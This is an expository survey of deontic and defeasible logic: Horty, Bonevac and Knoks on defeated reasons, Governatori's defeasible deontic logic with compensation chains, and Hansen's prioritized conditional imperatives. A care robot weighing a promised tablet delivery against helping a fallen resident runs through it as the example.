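### Four senses of "keeping force"

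A defeated reason could keep force in any of these senses:

1. It still counts as a reason.
2. It returns when the stronger reason goes away.
3. It adds weight when joined with other reasons.
4. It affects how the agent carries out the winning act.

The promise to Ada keeps force in the first sense by Horty's definition, and in the second because the delivery default can become binding again if a nurse reaches Ben first. But the second sense is weak. A default can return as long as its rule is still stored, so excluded defaults can return too. If the hospital cancels Ada's operation and she stops fasting, the promise becomes a reason again, although it was not one while she fasted.

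Reinstatement also has an odd consequence for cautious reasoners. Thomason points out that refusing to use defaults below some level of confidence can enable new conclusions, so a sceptic may have to believe things that others reject. For example, if the robot stops trusting an unreliable fall sensor, it no longer concludes that it ought to help Ben, and instead concludes that it ought to carry on to Ada.

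For the fourth sense, suppose the robot can either lift Ben itself, which takes an hour, or keep him comfortable until a nurse comes, which takes ten minutes. Both options are equally good for Ben, but Ada waits less with the second. Horty's theory does not pick the second option, because the delivery default requires delivery by noon and both options miss that deadline.

The designer can get the right result by adding the default "promised → keep the delay short". Keeping the delay short is compatible with helping Ben, so the default about helping does not defeat the new one. The promise is then a defeated reason to deliver by noon and a good reason to keep the delay short. This is consistent because, on Horty's account, a reason is always a reason for something in particular. But the promise influences how the robot helps Ben only through the new default, and if the designer forgets to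 write it, the robot will be indifferent between a delay of ten minutes and one of an hour.

### Why weak reasons do not add up

The third sense is called accrual. Suppose the robot has promised noon tablets to Ada, Cal and Dee, and helping Ben ranks above each delivery. Three missed deliveries might together matter more than a minor fall. In Horty's theory, the deliveries cannot together outweigh helping Ben, because one stronger default is enough to defeat a weaker one. The default about helping defeats the default for each delivery separately, however many deliveries there are.

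Changing the definition of defeat would not be enough, because a ranking of individual defaults doesn't contain the necessary information. Suppose reasons have numerical weights that can be added.

| Tablets | Weight of each delivery | Weight of helping Ben | Weight of three deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Urgent | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Helping outweighs any one delivery in both rows, so the ranking is the same. But helping outweighs all three deliveries together in the first row and is outweighed by them in the second. No method that uses only the ranking can give both answers.

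One solution is to write a combined default, with all three promises as its premise and all three deliveries as its conclusion, and rank it above helping. This works within Horty's logic, but each combination of promises needs its own default and its own rank, and ten promises have 1,013 combinations of two or more.

Adding up weights takes less work, but it assumes that the reasons are independent. A robot might have both a prescription and a nurse's reminder as reasons to bring Ada's tablets. If the nurse was only reading out the prescription, adding the two weights counts the same reason twice.

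Knoks and van der Torre make a more general proposal in *Reason based detachment*. They define a detachment system as a relation that takes an issue and a set of reasons, each with a value, and assigns a value to the issue, so the verdict can depend on the whole set. They call the weighing scale the dominant model of how reasons combine, though it has detractors. If a system adds weights as a scale does, a defeated reason keeps force in the third sense. The promise to Ada reduces the margin by which helping Ben wins, and further promises could outweigh helping him.

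### Reasons as conditionals

Horty's defaults are rules of inference, so they cannot appear as statements in the robot's conclusions. Nicholas Asher, Michael Morreau and Daniel Bonevac instead express reasons as conditionals in the language of the logic:

promised > O(deliver)

The sign > means "if ..., then normally ...". On their account, a reason is the true antecedent of a true conditional of this kind. After Ben falls, it is still true that the robot promised, and the conditional also remains true. Only the inference to O(deliver) fails, so the promise remains a reason, as it does for Horty.

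This definition keeps too many reasons. If Ada is fasting, a more specific conditional about fasting residents blocks the conclusion that the robot ought to deliver, but the general conditional is still true, so the promise still counts as a reason to bring her the tablets. Horty's theory avoids this by excluding the default.

Bonevac later changed the account to handle reasons that leave the agent a choice. Suppose you owe someone a horse and have two, Blackie and Tawny. You seem to have a reason to give Blackie and a reason to give Tawny, but no duty to give both. Yet if every undefeated reason produces an ought, and neither of these reasons is defeated, you ought to give both. Horty's theory has the same problem if one adds the principle that a reason to do either of two things is a reason to do each.

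Bonevac's solution is to treat a reason as something closer to a permission. Let α mean that an action meets the minimal demands of reason, and let ⇝ be a defeasible "if ..., then". The promise is a pro tanto reason to deliver if this holds:

promised ⇝ (deliver ⇝ α)

If the robot has promised to deliver, then other things being equal, it would be reasonable to deliver. Bonevac also defines on-balance reasons, which depend on background information about the situation. The promise is an on-balance reason to deliver if that information supports the conclusion that delivering would be reasonable when combined with the promise, but not without it.

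After Ben's fall, the account implies both that delivering would be reasonable and that helping would be. Bonevac accepts results like this. For example, a promise can give you an on-balance reason to hand over Blackie, while your daughter's daily rides give you an on-balance reason not to. Adding a principle against contradictory on-balance reasons avoids this, but then neither conclusion follows. If Ada is fasting, a more specific rule can imply that delivering would not be reasonable. The promise is then still a pro tanto reason but not an on-balance one, so the account can distinguish this case from Ben's fall.

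Bonevac's account does not, however, imply that the robot ought to go to Ben. He argues that reasons produce oughts collectively, if at all, and that moving from reasons to an ought can require weighing that goes beyond logic. For example, his daughter's wish for a horse is a reason to give her one, but he has no duty to do so. A designer who adopted this account would need a separate measure of the strength of reasons to settle even the robot's main decision.

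The horses also illustrate the fourth sense of keeping force. Your preference for Blackie does not cancel the debt, but it can be enough to decide which horse you hand over if your other horses would suit your creditor better. Similarly, the promise to Ada is too weak to stop the robot from helping Ben, but it is enough to decide whether the robot lifts him or calls a nurse.

### Contributory and hedged principles

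Another way to represent a defeated reason is to write the exception into the principle. Knoks, in *Moral Principles*, compares this with ranking principles by weight. The paper appeared in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, a conference volume that Liu, Marra and colleagues (2021) edited. For the robot, the two views look like this:

- **Contributory:** the promise counts in favour of delivering, but a fall counts more strongly in favour of helping.
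- **Hedged:** if the robot has promised, it ought to deliver, unless someone has fallen.

After a fall, the hedged principle does not apply, but Ada's promise is still a defeated reason in both models. Knoks defines a reason in both as a fact that makes the premise of a principle true, and the promise does this whether or not the hedge blocks the principle. Knoks also proves that every set of weighted contributory principles has a hedged counterpart with the same reasons, defeats and oughts. The hedges in these counterparts mention only the premises of conflicting principles.

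The proof holds, but its philosophical significance depends on the definition. Someone who thinks a blocked principle provides no reason will reject the definition and still regard the two views as rivals.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has argued that hedged principles cannot account for residual reasons or for how reasons combine. Knoks replies that these arguments cannot work if the hedged and contributory models are equivalent. The reply is fair for residual reasons if one accepts the definition. It is less convincing for combining reasons, because the contributory model also compares principles in pairs. Three weak principles cannot jointly outweigh a strong one in either model, so the equivalence only shows that both models share this limitation.

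The pairwise comparison also defeats some reasons that it should not. Knoks treats two principles as contrary if they both belong to a minimal set of principles that cannot all be satisfied. Suppose the robot has norms of different strengths for three errands, and time for any two errands but not all three. The strongest norm outweighs the second strongest, although the robot could satisfy both. This happens even if nobody has asked for the third errand, because the definition covers every stored principle, not just the triggered ones.

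### Promises that never counted

Contributory principles have trouble with promises extracted by threat. A defender of the contributory view can add a weightier principle against keeping such promises, but the promise would still be some reason to do as one said. Knoks finds it more plausible that such a promise gives no reason at all. His mixed model therefore gives contributory principles hedges of their own. The threat undercuts the promise, so the promise provides no reason and cannot outweigh anything.

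Knoks also gives a procedure for turning mixed principles into purely hedged ones. It adds to each principle's hedge the premises of all conflicting principles that are at least as strong. He claims that the result is equivalent whenever the original hedges do not mention the premises of conflicting principles. The care robot provides a counterexample:

1. In the mixed model, "if someone has fallen, help, unless a nurse is attending" outranks "if promised, deliver".
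2. A nurse reaches Ben. This undercuts the first principle, so it no longer outweighs the second, and the robot ought to deliver.
3. The procedure turns the second principle into "if promised, the robot ought to deliver, unless someone has fallen".
4. Ben has still fallen, so the hedge blocks the duty to deliver.

The translation therefore loses the second sense of keeping force. Changing the new hedge to "unless someone has fallen and no nurse is attending" could repair it. The equivalence between hedged and purely contributory principles still holds, because contributory principles have no hedges that could undercut them.

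### The dispute with particularism

Coerced promises also matter to the debate over whether morality needs principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists see moral principles as at best crutches, which a morally sensitive person would not need and which might even lead to error. Generalists hold that rational moral thought depends on a suitable supply of principles. Particularists argue against the view that principles always contribute in the same way by pointing out that a fact can be a reason in one situation and no reason in another.

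In Ross's example, a man breaks an appointment to prevent an accident but still recognises the duty he did not fulfil, which supports the opposite view. The two cases are compatible, because the accident gives the man something more important to do without affecting his promise, whereas a threat removes what normally makes a promise binding. It seems best to say that some defeated reasons keep their force, while other facts no longer count as reasons.

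That leaves open whether principles can specify which is which. Horty (2012) applies his theory, which already contains defaults that exclude other defaults, to particularist arguments. Thomason reports that Horty defends a more moderate position than Dancy's. Väyrynen, in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, describes the generalist idea that if Anna ought to help Adam, who is very badly off, some general principle must help explain why. Knoks lists Väyrynen's theory among those that naturally combine contributory principles with hedges.

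Suppose an object looks red to someone, but an infallible oracle tells her it is blue. It is hard to say whether the oracle's testimony outweighs the evidence of her eyes, stops it from counting as evidence, or does both. Knoks argues that clear cases of both would give the mixed view an advantage, because the hedged view cannot distinguish them from ordinary outweighing. He admits that the oracle example is controversial.

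Particularists can also reply that the list of circumstances that invalidate a promise may have no end. Threats, deceit and release are obvious entries, but others will turn up. This is a practical problem for the robot because its norm base is finite and a promise counts as a reason unless some stored rule excludes it. Suppose the designer did not think of deceit, and another resident tricks the robot into promising him Ada's tablets. The robot would have a reason to hand them over. If Ben's fall stopped it from doing so, it would still treat the trickster as someone it had let down.

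## Defeasible deontic logic: rules, superiority and compensation

A designer who finds out that residents can trick the robot into making promises will want to add an exception, and the robot must then work out its duties again. Defeasible deontic logic suits such revisions because its exceptions are ordinary rules and a program can compute their consequences quickly. It grew out of Donald Nute's defeasible logic. *Reasoning About Prescription and Description Using Prioritized Default Rules* (Cassano, Areces and Castro, 2018) lists Nute with Horty and Alchourrón among the first to combine nonmonotonic and deontic logic. Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and their colleagues developed the deontic version and applied it mainly to legal rules.

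### Facts, rules and superiority

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, define a theory as a triple (F, R, >). F is a set of facts, R is a set of rules, and the superiority relation > settles which of two opposing rules wins. Defeasible logic has three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule, a → b, has no exceptions: whenever a holds, so does b.
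- A defeasible rule, a ⇒ b, leads from a to b unless an opposing rule stops it.
- A defeater, a ⇝ b, can block the conclusion ¬b but can never establish b.

For example, a shop's rules might include a defeater for premium customers who place special orders. It blocks their obligation to pay within seven days but doesn't oblige them to pay late.

The deontic version mostly uses defeasible rules and defeaters. If a holds and nothing defeats the rule a ⇒O b, the obligation O(b) follows. Putting the operator O into the norm, as Prakken recommended, lets the logic record violations.

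Each conclusion is a simple statement or its negation, and two rules conflict only if one concludes q and the other ¬q. "Help" and "deliver" do not conflict in this sense. The designer therefore needs a separate rule to represent the shortage of time:

| Name | Rule |
|---|---|
| r1 | fallen ⇒O help |
| r2 | fallen ⇒O ¬deliver |
| r3 | promised ⇒O deliver |
| r4 | ⇒O lock |

The ranking is r2 > r3. Rule r4 has no condition, so it always applies. If the designer forgot r2, the robot would derive both O(help) and O(deliver) without detecting any conflict.

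### Proving and refuting an obligation

A rule is applicable if everything in its condition holds, and discarded if some part of its condition provably fails. Let ∼q be the opposite of q, let R[q] be the set of obligation rules and defeaters for q, and let Rd[q] be the same set without the defeaters. The conditions below leave out permissions.

O(q) is provable, written +∂O(q), if it is already a fact or if all three of these conditions hold:

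| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The facts do not rule out O(q) | O(∼q) ∉ F and ¬O(q) ∉ F |
| Some defeasible rule for q is applicable | ∃r ∈ Rd[q]: r is applicable |
| Every rule for the opposite is discarded or loses to an applicable rule for q | ∀s ∈ R[∼q]: s is discarded, or ∃t ∈ R[q]: t is applicable and t > s |

O(q) is refuted, written −∂O(q), if it is not a fact and at least one of these conditions holds:

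| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The facts rule out O(q) | O(∼q) ∈ F or ¬O(q) ∈ F |
| Every defeasible rule for q is discarded | ∀r ∈ Rd[q]: r is discarded |
| Some applicable rule for the opposite loses to no applicable rule for q | ∃s ∈ R[∼q]: s is applicable, and ∀t ∈ R[q]: t is discarded or not t > s |

After Ben falls, no rule opposes r1 or r4, so O(help) and O(lock) are provable. The promise makes r3 applicable, but r2 is also applicable and no rule for delivering is stronger than r2. O(deliver) is therefore refuted and O(¬deliver) is provable. This conflict does not affect O(lock), because a rule can be defeated only by a rule with the opposite conclusion.

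O(deliver) would also be refuted if the robot had promised nothing, but the proof would be different. Without the promise, r3 is discarded, whereas here r2 is applicable and r3 is too weak to beat it. A robot that stores its proofs therefore keeps a record that Ada had a claim.

Under the third condition for provability, the rule that supports q need not defeat every opposing rule itself, so several rules can defeat them together. Governatori and colleagues call such rules a team. Suppose a prescription and a nurse's instruction each require the robot to deliver, while a quiet-hours rule and a rule about saving stock each forbid it. The prescription outranks the quiet-hours rule, the nurse's instruction outranks the stock rule, and nothing else is ranked. Neither rule for delivering defeats both opposing rules, but each defeats one, so O(deliver) is provable. The strengths of the rules in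 a team are not added together, because a single stronger rule must still defeat each opposing rule.

Defeaters can also belong to a team, so the designer can use them to reinstate Ada's delivery. When a nurse reaches Ben, the defeater "attended ⇝ ¬help" blocks O(help). A second defeater, "attended ⇝ deliver", ranks above r2 and beats it. This defeater can't create a duty to deliver, but r3 creates one if the robot made a promise.

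If the facts are consistent and the superiority relation has no cycles, O(q) and O(∼q) are never both provable. If they were, each applicable rule for q would be defeated by a stronger rule for ∼q, which would be defeated by a still stronger rule for q, and so on without end. This is impossible with a finite set of rules and no cycles.

A loop between rules also has more limited effects than in Horty's theory, where a loop in the rules about a night light could leave the whole theory without an extension. Suppose one rule is "⇒O light" and a stronger one is "O(light) ⇒O ¬light". O(light) is then neither provable nor refuted, because proving it would first require refuting it, and vice versa. O(help) doesn't depend on either rule, so it remains provable.

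### Speed and its price

Governatori and colleagues prove that a program can compute every provable and refuted obligation in time proportional to the size of the theory, measured as the number of rules plus the number of times a literal (a simple statement or its negation) occurs in them. Their algorithm settles one literal at a time, deletes it from the conditions of other rules, removes rules that can no longer apply, and looks for rules whose conditions are now empty. Each deletion leaves less to do, so the total work cannot grow faster than the theory. If a nursing home doubles the size of its norm base, the computing time roughly doubles. In Horty's theory, each new default doubles the number of possible scenarios, although a good program would not check them all.

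This speed depends on a simple language, which handles equally strong duties poorly. If helping Ben did not outrank delivering, the designer would remove the ranking and add the rule "promised ⇒O ¬help", and each rule would then block its opposite. Neither O(help) nor O(deliver) would be provable, and the language cannot express O(help ∨ deliver). A robot that did nothing for either resident would therefore violate no obligation it could derive.

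The logic is sceptical, meaning it draws no conclusion from an unresolved conflict. Piazza and Sabatini (2025) object in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* that scepticism rules out viable obligations too early. Like Horty's conflict account, their logic accepts whatever follows from at least one extension, so the designer would still need a tie-breaking rule.

### The compensation operator

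Many legal rules state a duty together with what is owed if someone breaks it. The operator ⊗ combines the two in one rule:

promised ⇒O deliver ⊗ tell

This means that if the robot has promised, it ought to deliver, and if it violates that obligation, it ought to tell Ada. Longer chains are possible, and each item compensates for a violation of the one before. Formally, a rule is applicable for a later item only if its condition holds and every earlier item is provably obligatory and unfulfilled.

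The logic has had two definitions of "unfulfilled". In the 2012 version, the obligation to deliver counts as unfulfilled if "deliver" is not among the facts, so a robot with an hour left to deliver the tablets would already have to tell Ada they were not coming. A later version by Governatori, Silvano Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo requires a proof of ¬deliver, which is safer for a robot that acts over time.

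Governatori and colleagues illustrate the operator with a 2009 Australian consumer credit law, which forbids engaging in credit activities without a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. They encode the ban and the penalty as one chain, and add a stronger rule that permits credit activities for licence holders. An unlicensed lender has to pay the penalty, but for a licensed lender the permission defeats the ban, so there is no obligation to violate and no penalty is due.

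The operator also affects judgements of compliance. Suppose a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. She pays late with 10% interest. If the contract is a single chain, she has complied, though to a lower degree than if she had paid on time. If each clause is a separate rule, she has violated two of them, which Governatori and colleagues think is the wrong legal verdict.

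### Two ways to encode the message to Ada

In the first encoding, the chain "promised ⇒O deliver ⊗ tell" replaces r3 and still ranks below r2. It is now past noon, and the facts are promised, fallen and ¬deliver.

1. Ben has fallen, so r2 is applicable.
2. No rule for delivering is stronger than r2, so O(deliver) is refuted.
3. The chain is applicable for "tell" only if O(deliver) is provable, so it is discarded for "tell".
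4. No other rule concludes "tell", so O(tell) is refuted.

Overriding the duty to deliver therefore blocks the compensation. The robot can even prove that it has no obligation to tell Ada.

In the second encoding, r3 stays as it was and the designer adds r5, "¬deliver ⇒O tell".

1. O(deliver) is refuted as before.
2. ¬deliver is a fact, so r5 is applicable.
3. No rule concludes ¬tell, so O(tell) is provable.

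Ada gets her message. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo point out the same difference in the conference volume edited by Liu and colleagues. With a separate rule, the second duty can be in force even when the first act is not obligatory.

Two further cases show that the second encoding is not better in every case. In one, Ada is fasting before an operation, and the defeater "fasting ⇝ ¬deliver" suspends the promise. In the other, the robot never promised her anything.

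| Why Ada gets no tablets | Should the robot tell her? | deliver ⊗ tell | ¬deliver ⇒O tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stood idle | yes | yes | yes |
| The robot helped Ben | yes | no | yes |
| Ada is fasting | no | no | yes |
| The robot promised nothing | no | no | yes |

The chain fails in one case because it makes the message a remedy for wrongdoing, but the robot did nothing wrong by helping Ben. The separate rule fails in two cases because it applies regardless of why the tablets are missing.

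The chain is appropriate when the second duty should lapse along with the first. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, use one for a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid. The cube must stay out of the centre cell, and if it is there, it must leave. A green sign permits the cube to enter the cell, and this permission outranks the chain. While the sign is green, the cube correctly has no duty to leave.

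For a care robot, the designer can keep the chain for violations and add a rule for overrides:

r6: promised, O(¬deliver) ⇒O tell

After Ben's fall, r2 makes O(¬deliver) provable, so r6 is applicable. If Ada is fasting, the defeater blocks O(deliver) without establishing O(¬deliver), so r6 is discarded. The rule is also discarded if there was no promise. The chain and r6 together give the right answer in all four cases.

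The new rule, r6, also lets the robot tell Ada as soon as Ben falls. The condition of r5 is the plain statement ¬deliver, which an obligation not to deliver does not satisfy. Under r5 the robot therefore waits until the delivery has failed, unless it has another rule for predicting the failure.

The repair depends on how the designer writes the exception. If the home replaces the defeater with a duty to withhold tablets from fasting residents, O(¬deliver) is provable in that case too, and r6 needs a further condition.

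If the robot has been idle and then tells Ada, it still counts under the chain as having complied with the rule, but to a lower degree. That makes sense for an invoice, where interest makes up for late payment, but a message does not make up for missing tablets. A home that wants to record this as a failure should check whether O(deliver) was provable and unfulfilled, not only whether the robot complied with the chain.

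### Joining obligations

When the robot stands idle, O(deliver) and O(tell) are both provable. Joining them would produce Prakken and Sergot's pragmatic oddity, a duty to do both. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo prevent this by checking the order of the steps in a proof. For two obligations, O(p ∧ q) is provable if:

1. O(p) and O(q) are each provable.
2. The proof reaches O(p) without having first established ¬q.
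3. The proof reaches O(q) without having first established ¬p.

Here O(tell) depends on ¬deliver, so the third condition fails under both encodings. It also fails if the dependence is indirect, for instance if a violation triggers a duty through an intermediate rule or defeats a rule that would otherwise have blocked the duty.

The same duty may have two sources. Suppose the robot must visit Ada to apologise if it fails to deliver her tablets, but must also visit every resident daily. Only one of the two proofs of O(visit) depends on the failure. The other is enough to establish the duty, so the robot ought both to deliver the tablets and to visit her.

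The paper also gives a test of independence that doesn't use the order of steps. The test is whether the obligation is still provable after deleting the violation from the facts, along with any factual rule that could establish it. The paper shows that this test agrees with its proof conditions.

Joining makes the computation harder, because *n* literals have 2ⁿ possible conjunctions. The algorithm therefore checks only the conjunctions that appear in the condition of some rule. Each check takes time polynomial in the size of the theory.

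### Unresolved conflicts and weak permission

An act is weakly permitted if the obligation not to do it is refuted. When equally strong rules require and forbid an act, both obligations are refuted, so defeasible deontic logic permits the agent to do the act or not. Researchers have recently tried to explain this result in terms of arguments, which are chains of rules leading from facts to a conclusion. Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret had already matched a variant of the logic with an argumentation system in *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic*.

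In *Deontic Argumentation*, a November 2025 workshop paper, Governatori and Rotolo prove that two standard methods for choosing acceptable arguments do not give these permissions. They propose a method that builds up lists of accepted and rejected arguments step by step. When two such arguments oppose each other, the method rejects both, then accepts both permissions because no argument is left to attack them. They prove that the method always gives a single result without conflicts. They expect it to match defeasible deontic logic exactly, but have not proved this. Their definitions contain no superiority relation, so the method covers a tie between Ben and Ada but not the original case.

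How a logic treats an unresolved conflict can affect other duties. Suppose two equally strong instructions require the robot to take Ada to the garden and to keep her indoors. Another rule, unranked against the duty to lock the medicine cabinet, requires the robot to unlock the cabinet if it ought to take her to the garden. In defeasible deontic logic, the duty to take her to the garden is refuted, so the rule about unlocking is discarded and O(lock) is provable. Logicians call this ambiguity blocking. Under ambiguity propagation, the doubt about the garden extends to the cabinet, and the robot can't conclude that it should lock the cabinet. Governatori and Rotolo report that legal reasoning supports both approaches, and that the extension DDL+ includes both.

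The main example concerns the Sea Watch 3, a ship that rescues migrants in the Mediterranean. In 2019 the Italian government banned it from rescue operations near Italy, while maritime law required it to help vessels in distress. In the example, a ship that is permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear. If neither norm has priority, whether the ship has these duties depends on whether a weak permission is enough. In another version, the duties apply whenever the ship has no obligation to assist. The conflict then triggers them directly, although the ship has violated nothing.

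A designer could write the rule about Ada in the same way, as "promised, ¬O(deliver) ⇒O tell". Unlike r6, this rule would apply when the duties to Ben and Ada are tied, because O(deliver) is refuted but O(¬deliver) is not provable. But in a tie the robot is still permitted to deliver, so it might tell Ada that her tablets are not coming and then bring them.

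## Norm systems with a priority ordering

Defeasible deontic logic settles a conflict by comparing individual rules. Another approach is to choose a set of norms that the agent can follow together and then work out what that set requires. Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, argues that when norms conflict, an agent can at best be expected to follow a maximal subset of them. A priority ordering ought to help choose the subset, but he found that the existing methods gave wrong answers even in simple cases.

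### Norms as pairs

A command such as "deliver the tablets you have promised" is neither true nor false, so Hansen represents a norm as an object with a condition and a demand but no truth value. Hansen then defines "ought" in terms of what the norms demand. "The robot ought to deliver Ada's tablets" can be true because it describes what the commands in force require.

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, rests on the same distinction. Arieli, van Berkel and colleagues, in *Deontic Reasoning Based On Inconsistency Measures*, define a norm as a pair (φ, ψ), read as "given φ, it ought to be that ψ". The facts are the input, and an output operation turns them into obligations. The simplest operation collects the demand of every norm whose condition follows from the facts, together with whatever those demands entail:

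out₁(F, N) = Th({ψ : (φ, ψ) ∈ N and φ ∈ Th(F)})

F is the set of facts, N is the set of norms, and Th again means "all the logical consequences of". Three stronger operations add reasoning by cases, chaining (where one obligation can trigger another norm), or both.

| Operation | Reasoning by cases | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| out₁ | no | no |
| out₂ | yes | no |
| out₃ | no | yes |
| out₄ | yes | yes |

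Suppose the robot knows that either Ben or Cal has fallen, but not which one. One norm requires it to call a nurse if Ben has fallen, and another requires the same if Cal has. The robot has a duty to call under out₂ but not under out₁, because neither condition follows from what it knows.

The output contains obligations, not new norms. Parent and van der Torre suggest that methods of this kind usually derive only unconditional obligations because, if norms have no truth values, they cannot follow from other norms.

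Hansen rejects a general policy of treating conditional norms as demands to make the statement "if φ, then ψ" true, though this may seem simpler. If the police stop you, you must show your driving licence. On that reading, this norm would also require someone without a licence to avoid being stopped. Similarly, a care robot with a broken arm would have a duty to ensure that nobody falls, perhaps by strapping the residents to their chairs.

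In the basic operations, facts trigger norms but do not enter the output. Variants with "throughput" add the facts to the output, so that the agent can combine them with obligations. For example, if people with a cold must stay in bed or wear a scarf, then someone with a cold who is not in bed must wear a scarf. Throughput also makes the facts obligatory, so if you have hit someone, it ought to be that you have hit someone. Hansen finds this tolerable, since no norm demands the hitting. But he shows that combining throughput with reasoning by cases turns every norm back into a plain conditional, which brings back the problem with the driving licence.

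### Constrained output

After Ben's fall, out₁ yields both help and deliver. To deal with such conflicts, Makinson and van der Torre added constraints, which are statements that the output must be consistent with. A set of norms is acceptable if its output is consistent with the constraints, and maximal if adding any other norm would make it unacceptable.

Arieli and colleagues illustrate this with someone who has broken a promise. She ought to keep the promise, she ought not to apologise if she keeps it, and she ought to apologise if she does not. Under out₃ without constraints, the three norms together produce a contradiction, and there are three maximal sets, each of which omits one norm. The only obligation that follows from all three sets is to keep the promise or apologise. If the fact that she has not kept the promise is also a constraint, the norm about keeping it must be dropped.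 The other two norms then form the only maximal set, and she ought to apologise.

The care robot's facts are the same as before, and the one about the shortage of time, ¬(help ∧ deliver), is also a constraint. There are two maximal sets (each norm again goes by the name of what it demands):

| Norms in the set | Output under out₃ |
|---|---|
| help, lock, tell | help, lock, tell |
| deliver, lock, tell | deliver, lock |

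Both sets contain the norm about telling Ada, but only helping Ben triggers it, because the robot then cannot deliver. Arieli and colleagues call a conclusion sceptical if every maximal set yields it and credulous if at least one does. These correspond to Horty's disjunctive and conflict accounts, respectively. The sceptical conclusions are that the robot ought to lock the cabinet and that it ought to help Ben or deliver, with no preference yet for helping Ben.

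### Using the ranking

For unconditional norms, Hansen recommends a method that Gerhard Brewka published in 1989. The method goes through the norms from strongest to weakest and keeps each one whose demand is consistent with the facts and the demands already kept. If the ranking leaves some norms unordered, the method is applied to every complete order that respects the ranking, and each order may produce a different set of norms. Suppose your mother wants cucumbers or spinach for dinner, your father wants no cucumbers, and your sister, whose wishes rank lowest, wants no spinach. The method keeps your parents' requests, so you ought to buy spinach.

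The method does not work for conditional norms. In one of Hansen's examples, you must wear boots when you leave the house and must not wear them when you stay in. The two demands contradict each other, so the method would keep only one of these norms, although they can never apply at the same time. Checking only the norms whose conditions hold avoids this mistake but leads to another, which Hansen illustrates with a puzzle about a party.

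### Drinking and driving

You are going to a party and have received three requests, in descending order of strength:

1. Your mother says that if you drink, you must not drive: drink → ¬drive.
2. Your best friend says that if you go to the party, you must drive: party → drive.
3. An acquaintance says that if you go to the party, you must have a drink: party → drink.

Hansen thinks it is clear that you should drive and refuse the drink. Consider a procedure that repeatedly applies the strongest triggered norm that is consistent with the results so far:

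1. Going to the party triggers the requests of your friend and your acquaintance. Your friend's is stronger, so you ought to drive.
2. Your acquaintance's request is compatible with driving, so you ought to drink.
3. Drinking triggers your mother's instruction, but it contradicts the duty to drive, so the procedure skips it.

You therefore ought to drink and drive. The procedure violates the strongest norm to satisfy the weakest, because it took your mother's instruction into account only after it had settled that you would drive.

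Brewka and Thomas Eiter's method avoids this by testing whole sets. It takes a set of norms, lists every norm that would be triggered if you satisfied them all, and goes through that list from strongest to weakest. The set passes if the result is the same set. The set containing your friend's and your acquaintance's requests fails, because satisfying them triggers your mother's instruction, which then displaces your friend's request. The only set that passes consists of your mother's instruction and your acquaintance's request, so you ought to drink and not drive. Horty's logic gives the same answer, because the mother's default defeats the friend's and nothing defeats the acquaintance's.

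Christian Straßer and Pere Pardo, in the conference volume of Liu and colleagues, point out that Brewka and Eiter's original definition was stricter because it also required that the step-by-step procedure could reach the result. Under that definition, the party puzzle has no solution.

Hansen keeps Brewka's strongest-first order but changes the test. He asks whether the agent can obey all the norms in a set, and an agent can obey a conditional norm without triggering it. For example, someone told "visit me if you come to Luxembourg next month" does nothing wrong by staying at home. A norm therefore passes if the facts are consistent with "if φ, then ψ" for that norm and every norm already kept. You can obey your mother by not drinking, so her instruction goes in first. Your friend's request also goes in, because you can drive without drinking. Your acquaintance's request would make it impossible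 to obey all three, so it stays out.

| Method | Norms kept | Result | Request you disregard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest triggered norm first | friend, acquaintance | drink and drive | your mother's |
| Brewka and Eiter; Horty | mother, acquaintance | drink, don't drive | your friend's |
| Hansen | mother, friend | drive | your acquaintance's |

Hansen reads norms as plain conditionals only when selecting them. To derive obligations, he uses the selected norms that are triggered, which avoids the problem with the driving licence. On most of his definitions of "ought", you then have no obligation to refuse the drink, because no norm requires it. But you are not permitted to drink, if an act is permitted only when it is compatible with obeying some selected set of norms. The usual equivalence between "not permitted" and "obligatory not to" therefore fails.

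Strongest-first selection can also use constrained output, adding a norm only if the output remains consistent. Under out₃ this gives Hansen's answer, because the duty to drink triggers your mother's instruction and the conflict appears in the output. Under out₁, which has no chaining, your mother's instruction never applies, so all three norms pass the test and give the wrong answer, that you ought to drink and drive. Hansen prefers his own test because it selects the same norms whatever the output operation.

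### Corporal O'Reilly's window

Horty defends the opposite verdict in a case with the same structure. Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three officers. The Colonel wants the window open whenever the heat is on. The Major, who ranks below the Colonel, wants it closed during the winter. The Captain, who ranks below both, wants the heat on during the winter. Horty concludes that O'Reilly should turn on the heat and open the window. A soldier who disobeys an order faces a court-martial unless obeying it would have meant disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. O'Reilly disobeys the Major but has this excuse, because closing the window with the heat on would disobey the Colonel.

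Hansen replies that O'Reilly creates the excuse himself. As long as the heat is off, he can keep the window closed without disobeying anyone above the Captain. Leaving the heat off is also excusable by Horty's own standard, because turning it on would force O'Reilly to disobey either the Colonel or the Major. If the heat is already on, both methods require him to open the window.

Hansen's factory example makes Horty's verdict harder to accept. A sign from the director tells a trainee to press the red button if a light flashes. The foreman tells him never to press it. A colleague then suggests short-circuiting the light for fun. By Horty's reasoning, the trainee should make the light flash and press the button, since the director outranks the foreman. Hansen expects that a trainee who did this would lose his job.

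Hansen has two further objections to Brewka and Eiter's method, which he says apply to Horty's as well. The first is that adding the weakest request can remove the duty to satisfy a stronger one. If your acquaintance had said nothing, the method would have required you to drive. The second is that the method can fail to produce any set. Suppose your doctor tells you to wear a scarf if you go out, your friends ask you to go out without one, and your aunt, who ranks lowest, wants a letter. No set passes the test, so you get no guidance even about the letter. Hansen's method keeps the doctor's and the aunt's requests.

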